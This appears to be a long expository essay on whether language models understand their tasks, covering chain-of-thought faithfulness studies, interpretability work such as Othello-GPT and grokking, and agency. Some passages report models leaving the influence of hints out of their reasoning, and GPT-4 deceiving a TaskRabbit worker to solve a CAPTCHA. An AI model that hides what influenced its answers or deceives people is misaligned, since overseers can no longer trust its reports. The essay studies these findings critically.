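If steps help because of what they say, training a model on irrelevant steps should ruin it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with small models that they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next. It scores each cell *n* by

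$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. For a cell that is 7 moves from the start and 3 columns and 5 rows from the goal, *f* is 7 + 8 = 15. A trace lists the cells that A\* considers and the cells it finishes with, so a program can check every line.

Researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. They trained a second with the correct A\* trace for each maze as well, and a third with shuffled traces, so that each maze had its own correct solution but the steps for another maze. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model trained without traces solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces 79.9%, and the one trained on shuffled traces 83.3%. When the researchers repeated the comparison with mazes that looked more like caves, training on correct traces gave 56.2% and training on shuffled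 traces 89.1%. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given.

Even among models trained on correct traces, only about half of the correct solutions to the hardest mazes followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used then raised the cave model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. We might expect this because the reward checks only the result.

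It isn't clear why the shuffled traces helped. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled proportion grew, so they suggested that consistency matters more than meaning. Text that contains nothing about the maze can't store intermediate results about it, so Merrill and Sabharwal's explanation doesn't apply unless the traces carry information in a form the checking program can't detect. The program also marks a whole trace invalid if it contains a single illegal step.

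The experiment shows that a model can benefit from producing steps whose apparent meaning is irrelevant, but not that a language model ignores the meaning of its own steps. These models were trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights. They also compared ways of training a model, rather than editing a trained model's steps to see whether its answer changed. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried such edits in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still give the right answer after Lanham and colleagues cut the steps short or added mistakes. The effect of the edits varied greatly from task to task.

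### When the model already has the answer

This variation arises partly because models need their steps for some questions and not for others. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the final answer from the network's internal values, and asked another language model whether the text so far had revealed an answer.

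On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probe were already quite accurate at the beginning of the reasoning, but the text didn't reveal the answer until much later. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started at around chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the text's and the probe's rates of improvement, where 0 means the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

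Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. Training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise length could produce this pattern without any intent to perform, because it doesn't favour stopping early. Stopping as soon as the probe's confidence was high reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

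One model can also need written steps to answer a question that another can answer without them. In smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe was worse at predicting the answer early on, probably because these models had less of the relevant knowledge in their weights.

Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so some of the text that looks most like theatre is informative. DeepSeek's "aha moment" may therefore deserve a little more credit than the reward alone would suggest. However, the researchers found mixed evidence on whether the words and the internal shift happen at the same point.

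### Hints that the model doesn't mention

A model could use its written steps to reach an answer and still leave out something else that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

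Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young counted the model as influenced by the hint if it switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint or at most mentioned it in passing.

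Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that hints influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models weren't clearly better. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. An airline should worry about the second kind, because customers can easily write "you already approved this last week."

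DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge may have been more lenient, so the higher rate may not mean that the model had become more open. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on the judge. On the same answers, a keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases, and a combination of keywords and three other language models found them in 82.6%. For the professor hint, that combination found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 53.9%. Most of the disagreement was about chains of thought that mentioned the professor without clearly relying on the professor's opinion. A percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore means little without knowing the test and the judge.

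In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them only to choose an option, and short answers leave out most things. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss influences that the chain of thought reveals.

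*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such omissions in ordinary questions, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether a ticket is refundable and when asked whether the ticket is non-refundable. Reasoning models generally did better than other models, but their explanations still weren't always faithful.

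### Incomplete explanations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and no readable summary could include them all.

They support this by sampling many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint came close to 90% for one of their three models, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the missing mentions are mostly a matter of limited space. But any model that mentions a hint occasionally will show such a rise. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

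$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user normally sees one response, and 87% of those would still omit the hint.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They took a chain of thought that the model had written with the hint present but that didn't mention it, and inserted it after the same question without the hint. They then measured how much more probable the hinted answer became:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c_h) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid x, c)$$

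Here *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the model's original chain of thought, and *c*ₕ is the one it wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the effect was reliably above zero in all three models and on all three question sets. The text therefore helped change the answer, even though it never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that answers can depend on what the steps say. It also shows how a chain of thought can mislead a reader while helping to produce the answer. The models were small and hadn't been trained as reasoning models, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models or reasoning models.

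METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a different answer in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any steps. Its researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and added hints that were harder to use. One hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. A model that gives this answer to a problem it couldn't otherwise solve almost certainly used the hint.

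METR examined 21,272 runs where the models needed written steps to use the clue. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. Accepting either one was a looser standard than Anthropic's. The models didn't reliably say they were using a clue, even a complicated one, but their calculations usually revealed it. Another model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used. METR used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, so the rates might differ in ordinary use.

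These results fit Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem and *Reasoning Theater*. When a model can't solve a problem without storing intermediate results in text, the text has to contain them in some form, and so far that form has usually been readable. When the model can solve the problem without them, the text can contain almost anything. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes the tokens as contributing to the answer and sometimes reading as logical steps, but not as a faithful explanation of the computation. In the same way, a shopkeeper's written subtotals help her reach the right total but don't explain how she adds.

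People misreport their reasons too. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Most favoured the pairs on the right, but nobody gave the position as a reason. We wouldn't conclude from this that the shoppers don't reason, so it would be unfair to conclude it about a model that fails to mention a hint. But the model's account can still be wrong. For example, a model may claim to have carried the one when it computed the sum another way. This is a reason to check both people's and models' accounts against behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the shoppers.

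### What the refund agent's explanation is worth

Suppose the agent tells a customer, "Your ticket is basic economy, you booked it three days ago, and you have no insurance, so I can't refund it." The airline can check the facts against its database and the rule against its policy. If they are right, the agent can at least find the relevant rule and connect it to the case, which is some evidence that it understands the policy. The word "so" also suggests that these facts led to the decision, but the airline can't confirm that from the sentence alone.

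The airline could run its own version of the hint experiment by giving the agent the same booking many times and changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the customer is angry or claims that another agent promised a refund. If the decisions change but the explanations still cite only the ticket and the insurance, the explanations leave out a cause. For a customer whose reason is covered, the airline could also change only the insurance status and check that the decision changes.

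Written steps deserve more trust when the agent needs them to reach the answer. If a customer has six bookings with different fares and asks for the total refund, the agent probably has to write down subtotals, and a mistake in one is likely to affect the total. A simple refusal takes much less work, so its explanation is weaker evidence of how the agent decided.

The airline should read the chain of thought as well as the message to the customer, if it can. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), at least one developer's commercial models show users only a summary of the chain of thought. An airline that buys such a model may be reading a summary of an already incomplete account of how the model produced its answer.

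## What do the model's internal workings show?

An airline that can't rely on its agent's explanations might want to look inside the network instead. Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect every number it computes, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that we also understand the hardware and the matrix multiplications very well. But we don't know which procedure those multiplications carry out. Similarly, someone could record every signal in a computer chip without knowing whether the computer was sorting names or playing chess. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure by looking for circuits, which Millière and Buckner describe as the parts of a network that cause its behaviour on a particular task.

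### Reading activations and changing them

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe to read a particular piece of information from this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Suppose a layer of the refund agent had only two activations, and a probe for "this customer has insurance" learned *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. Activations of (3, 1) would give a score of 4, so the probe would classify the customer as insured. Activations of (0, 2) would give −3, so it would classify the customer as uninsured.

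If the probe is accurate in new conversations, the activations contain information about insurance. But the model may not use that information when it decides on a refund. Millière and Buckner call this kind of evidence merely correlational.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Adding *w* to (0, 2) gives (2, 1), which the probe scores at 2, so it now classifies the customer as insured. If the model then approves a refund it would otherwise have refused, the information affects its decisions. Researchers have run this kind of test on grammar. A verb that follows "The keys to the cabinet" should be plural, although the nearest noun is singular. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

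In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such findings to argue that language models can have three levels of understanding. They assume that understanding is a grasp of connections. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different ways of referring to the same thing, such as "basic economy" and "your cheapest fare". It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts and updates them, for example when a customer adds insurance to a booking. It has principled understanding if it has a compact procedure that produces the right answer for a whole class of cases.

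### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In this field, a feature is something a model has learned to distinguish in its input. Many researchers think models represent features as directions in the space of activations, like the direction *w* in the insurance example. A layer seems to hold more features than it has neurons, so the directions have to overlap. Individual neurons are very hard to interpret because each may help represent dozens or hundreds of features.

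One way to separate the features is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero entries often, but not always, correspond to something a person can name.

Templeton and colleagues used this method in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and found millions of features. One of them was active when the text named the Golden Gate Bridge or described it as "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for inputs about that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

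The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily answered that it had none. With the feature turned up, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour and its towers. It also steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

This is strong evidence that the feature can influence what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because it would never reach ten times its maximum on its own. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model could still answer questions about the bridge. Researchers also disagree about how reliable sparse autoencoders are. These autoencoders can split one concept into several features, or pick up a statistical artefact that the model doesn't use.

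Still, it is hard to explain a single internal state that responds to a name, a description and a photograph as a learned association between particular words. Beckmann and Queloz reasonably compare this state to a concept. But this is a modest level of understanding, since someone can recognise the Golden Gate Bridge in any photograph and know almost nothing else about it. Similarly, a refund agent could have a feature that reliably responds to basic economy tickets and still get the refund rule wrong.

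### A board that the network never saw

The best-known evidence that a language model can track a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

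In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model has about 25 million weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or any depiction of the board.

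After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%. Some positions in the withheld games can also arise from other openings, but the model's input contains only the moves, and those sequences were not in its training data.

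To find out how the model did this, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, while probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7%. When the researchers applied the more complex probes to an untrained network, the error rate was about 26%, so the probes alone couldn't explain the low error rate on the trained model.

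A sceptic could still object that a complicated probe can find things that a system doesn't represent. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A complicated enough classifier could detect jet streams in the model's numbers, but we wouldn't say the model understands them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum can express that combination. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained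 on the wrong categories. When an interpretability study finds nothing, the researchers' choice of categories may therefore be more to blame than the network.

Both teams also edited the network's activations so that one disc appeared to have a different owner, then compared the moves the model favoured with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the edit, Nanda and colleagues counted an average of 2.72 errors per position, where an error is an illegal move that the model included or a legal one that it left out. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer cut this to 0.10. Li and colleagues had already found that such edits worked on positions that no legal game can produce, reducing errors from 2.59 per position to 0.06. I find this the most persuasive result, because the model can't have learned those positions from its training games.

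Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares most affected the model's top move. In the version trained on random games, these were almost entirely the squares that made the move legal. A version trained on expert games was also sensitive to squares far from the move, which fits the way experts consider the whole board when choosing moves. Yet the expert version was worse at following the rules, probably because it was trained on far fewer games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time.

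*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) asks whether Othello-GPT understands the game's dynamics, including how a move changes the board and which moves are then legal. Evidence that the network tracks the board is only part of what we would need to answer this. We would also want to know how it updates the board, and whether it uses one general rule or many special ones.

### From memorised sums to a general rule

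The clearest known example of a network that learned a general rule is one trained on modular addition. Modular addition is addition on a loop, as with the days of the week. If we number the days from 0 to 6, four days after day 5 is day 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 is 2 more than 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

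The team worked out that the trained network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. In our example, 5 is five-sevenths of a turn and 4 is four-sevenths. Together they make nine-sevenths, which ends at the same point as two-sevenths, so the answer is 2. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, the network gets the remainder without dividing by 7.

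The network stores each rotation as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

For a loop of *P* numbers, ω = 2π*k*/*P*, where *k* is the number of full turns this circle makes in one pass through the loop. With *P* = 7 and *k* = 1, the number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, while 4 has −0.90 and −0.43. The formula gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine for 2. A matching formula gives the sine.

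The network then gives every possible answer, *c*, a score that is highest when turning back by *c* returns to the starting point:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

One circle isn't enough, because numbers close to the right answer also score well. On the slowest circle for 113 numbers, the two nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better but also give high scores to some numbers further away. Adding the scores from several circles cancels these mistakes. For 5 + 4 on a loop of seven, the scores are:

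| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The real network used five speeds (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and weighted them slightly differently. Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the computation. The network got considerably worse when they removed any one of the five speeds, but slightly better when they removed everything except those five, so the parts their account left out weren't helping.

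They could also follow the rule as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit for rotations gradually formed, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The training method penalised large weights, and the rotation circuit needed smaller weights than a memorised table did. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never moved from memorising to using the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorising and generalising circuits as the two that matter in this task.

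A network 8,000 passes into training would therefore have looked like a pure memoriser on any test of its answers, but by looking inside it the researchers could see that much of a general procedure was already in place.

Other networks have since learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that did the sums with images of numbers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn an algorithm that doesn't use these formulas.

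### Many mechanisms at once

Most networks are less tidy. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found many narrow rules in Othello-GPT, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one updated certain squares only when a player moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Other neurons tracked how far the game had progressed and favoured moves common near the end, such as those at the edge. The network seems to have learned many local versions of a rule for flipping discs that a person might state once for the whole board.

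This doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned badly. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the post about these findings, suggests that such a collection of heuristics may be close to the best the architecture allows. That seems plausible to me. A game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time within its layers. It also never writes down intermediate positions, so it has to work out the current board from all the moves more or less at once.

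Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found that, from around the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and the network may not need the whole board to find a legal move. Editing the board in late positions still changed the moves correctly, with only 0.112 errors per position, so Beckmann and Queloz may overstate the change when they say that the model's reliance on its board seems to falter at this stage. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts.

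Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was around 92. Others computed that it ended in 5 and that its last two digits were 95. No single pathway is a full method of addition, but together they give the right answer. The estimate and the last digit would often be enough, since any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If a model adds this way but its explanation describes carrying the one, the explanation is wrong even though the answer is right.

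Combining pathways causes problems only when they disagree, as in logic problems with strange content. Two groups of researchers reported in 2025 that language models have a circuit that processes the form of a syllogism correctly, whatever the words mean. But pathways that respond to content can overpower this circuit. For example, a model is more likely to accept that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, than to accept that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. Both conclusions follow from their premises, provided that apples exist.

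This helps explain the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found in behavioural tests. Such tests can't easily distinguish a model that has no general rule from one in which a stronger habit overrides the rule. Although a customer gets the same wrong decision in both cases, the difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a little training could perhaps strengthen an existing circuit, whereas a missing one would have to develop first.

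In 2025, Merullo and colleagues looked for this mixture across whole models. They estimated how much small changes to different parts of the weights would increase a model's average error over many inputs. Changing parts that the model uses for many inputs increases the average error a lot, while changing parts that it needs only for particular inputs barely affects it. When the researchers removed the parts needed only for particular inputs, the model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

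The airline puts its policy in the agent's input, so applying the policy resembles the abilities that survived. But the model was also trained on many other airlines' policies, and what it memorized of them could interfere. Beckmann and Queloz call the overall result a "motley mix" and compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

### From small networks to commercial models

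The most complete explanations come from the smallest networks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that working out how a network does modular addition took a great deal of manual work, although the network had only one layer and was trained on one task. Bigger models use more circuits, and larger ones, for much harder tasks.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, partly closed this gap by training seven kinds of language model on Othello, including the larger LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar representations of the board, so the original result wasn't specific to one network. But these models were trained specifically on Othello, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on general text would keep an equally accurate record of six bookings during a long conversation with a customer. Othello also has only 64 squares, nothing is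 hidden, and a simple program can determine what is on every square. Nobody could write such a program for everything relevant to a refund request, which makes it much harder to train the probes.

There is also direct evidence from commercial models. Anthropic's researchers can now automatically extract a circuit for a particular prompt, and have found circuits for planning a poem, suggesting a medical diagnosis and refusing a dangerous request. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a circuit that detects when a line of text is nearly full. It represents the number of characters so far and the line's maximum length, and rotates one relative to the other. This closely resembles how the small network adds, which suggests that rotations are useful to large models too.

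A circuit extracted for one prompt may not be the one the model uses for the next, though, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now several generations old. Some methods do work on newer and larger models, including the probes that Boppana and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. But researchers can predict a model's answer early without knowing how the model reached it. Keller and Eisenmann wrote in July 2026 that the field is still far from explaining everything language models do. Nobody has an account of a refund decision by a current commercial model that is nearly as complete as the account of 5 + 4 above.

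### From a mechanism to understanding

Even a complete account of a network's internal workings wouldn't settle whether it understands its task. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular-addition circuit satisfies the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. The circuit brings thousands of separate facts under one principle, the principle is true, and the network applies it to pairs that weren't in its training data.

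I think this is too generous, because the network can do nothing else with the principle. If someone changed the loop from 113 numbers to 114, the network would still give the answers for 113, because that number is built into its rotations. It also couldn't use what it had learned to work out what day of the week it will be in 40 days. A person who understood modular addition could easily do both. The network is better than a memorised table in that it has a general procedure, but Searle's desk adding machine has one too.

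Othello-GPT has a somewhat better claim to understanding. When researchers edit its activations to change which player owns a disc, the network nearly always predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is like answering a question about what would be legal if the disc had belonged to the other player, and Woodward's account treats the ability to answer such questions as central to understanding. However, researchers have to change the activations to pose these questions, and they have tried only questions about which moves are legal. The network may understand how the board affects legality without understanding anything about winning.

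Language models can use their abilities much more flexibly than these small networks. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle while the model is being used. They cite the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, as evidence that models are weak at fluid understanding. That evidence is out of date for the original puzzles, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, "Claude Opus 5," July 2026). The score doesn't show whether the model forms one compact rule for each puzzle or combines many partial ones, as Claude 3.5 did for addition.

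People also rely on shortcuts and have competing habits, so a mixture of mechanisms may not rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when a shortcut is misleading them and override it, whereas language models seem to have little central control over their mechanisms. A chain of thought may provide some of that control, since a reasoning model can write down a quick answer, check it and change it. But the same mechanisms produce the check, so it may repeat the original mistake.

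The most useful internal evidence about the refund agent would show both that it represents the relevant facts and that it applies the right rule to them. Suppose researchers found the direction for "this customer has insurance" and reversed it partway through the computation. If the agent applies the policy, its decision on a late economy cancellation should change when the customer is ill, but not when she has changed her plans. If insurance pushes the decision towards a refund in both cases, the agent represents insurance correctly but has learned the wrong connection between insurance and refunds. The researchers would need to repeat the test over many conversations, including ones with angry customers and odd requests, to find out how often other pathways determine the decision. An airline could pay for such a study of an open-weight model. If it only rents access to a commercial model,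 it can't see or edit the activations and has to judge the agent by its behavior.

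## How much of an agent's autonomy comes from the conditions it is given?

An airline that judges its agent by its behaviour is also judging everything people have put around the language model. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes Melanie Mitchell's objection that the testers had to prompt the model vigorously and guide it along the way, although the episode became famous as an example of a machine scheming on its own. GPT-4 could therefore have written the lie while contributing very little of the plan.

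### Who does which part of the work

We can judge how autonomous an agent is by asking who sets its goal, who divides it into steps, who supplies tools and memory, who checks the results, and who decides when to stop.

The refund agent's goal comes from the customer's request, and the airline's policy limits what she can have. The model divides up the work itself, since nobody tells it whether to look up the customer's profile or her reservation first. Developers supply the tools, and the agent's only memory is the conversation that the scaffold keeps in the model's input. Nothing checks a cancellation before it goes through. The model can finish early by transferring the customer to a person, but the scaffold limits how long it can carry on.

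So the model mainly chooses the steps and makes the decision. Those choices bear on whether it understands the policy, but the other conditions affect how well it seems to understand it. If developers made the cancellation tool reject late economy cancellations, the agent would break fewer rules without understanding them any better. If the scaffold dropped the beginning of a long conversation to save space, an agent that understood the policy perfectly could start approving the wrong refunds because it no longer had the booking date.

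### Butlin and Dung on agency

Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. By that description, the refund agent has some agency as soon as it can cancel a booking. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has a stricter requirement, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* He thinks an agent must be able to produce outputs that its "sensitivity to instrumental value" may explain. Something has instrumental value if it is a useful step towards a goal. A system is sensitive to this value if information about its goals changes it in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps. An image classifier doesn't meet this requirement because it only learns which label goes with which picture. Nor does a program whose success comes entirely from what its designers knew.

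Suppose the refund agent always looks up a booking before deciding. The behaviour meets Butlin's criterion if the model learned it because conversations with a lookup more often ended in a reward during training. But if a developer made the scaffold force a lookup at the start of every conversation, the lookup is evidence about the developer. Someone who sees only the transcript can't tell which happened.

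Butlin's judgments about actual systems also depend on the model's training and the software around it. He considers a chatbot without fine-tuning a borderline case. He thinks a chatbot trained on human preferences qualifies, though he has the reservation that the training scores replies to single prompts instead of whole conversations. He also counts the 25 characters that Park and colleagues created for a small virtual town in 2023. The software stores each character's memories, prompts the model to draw lessons from them, and uses the results in later prompts. His clearest case is Reflexion, a system built to evaluate its own attempts and learn from them.

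An agent in this sense does not need to have desires. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin attributes desires only to systems that acquire a coherent set of goals through learning and use those goals in practical reasoning. Designers give most language agents their goals, as the airline does.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung divides agency into five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some dimensions and below it on others. The last column applies his definitions to the refund agent.

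| Dimension | What it requires | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | People can usefully predict the system by attributing goals to it. At a higher level, it compares the expected value of possible actions. | It meets the minimal level. Whether it compares outcomes is unclear. |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt and relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge. | Low, because it waits for a customer to write. |
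| Efficacy | It affects the world without anyone else's help. | Some, because it can cancel a booking itself, though only in a database. |
| Planning | It has learned to take steps that pay off later. | Some, within one conversation. |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. | Disputed, for the same reasons that its beliefs and its explanations are. |

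Dung concluded that language models without extra software lack autonomy and efficacy, and Millière and Buckner similarly compare them to passive tools. This is less true now that developers routinely connect models to tools. Without changing the model's weights, a developer can raise an agent's efficacy by giving it another tool, and its autonomy by having the scaffold start a run automatically, for example whenever a flight is cancelled. Planning and intentionality are harder to supply from outside. So when a company announces that its agent has become more autonomous, it may have changed only the agent's permissions.

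### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on it on the same day in September 2026.

The two harnesses differed mainly in what information they kept available to the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit in the model's input.

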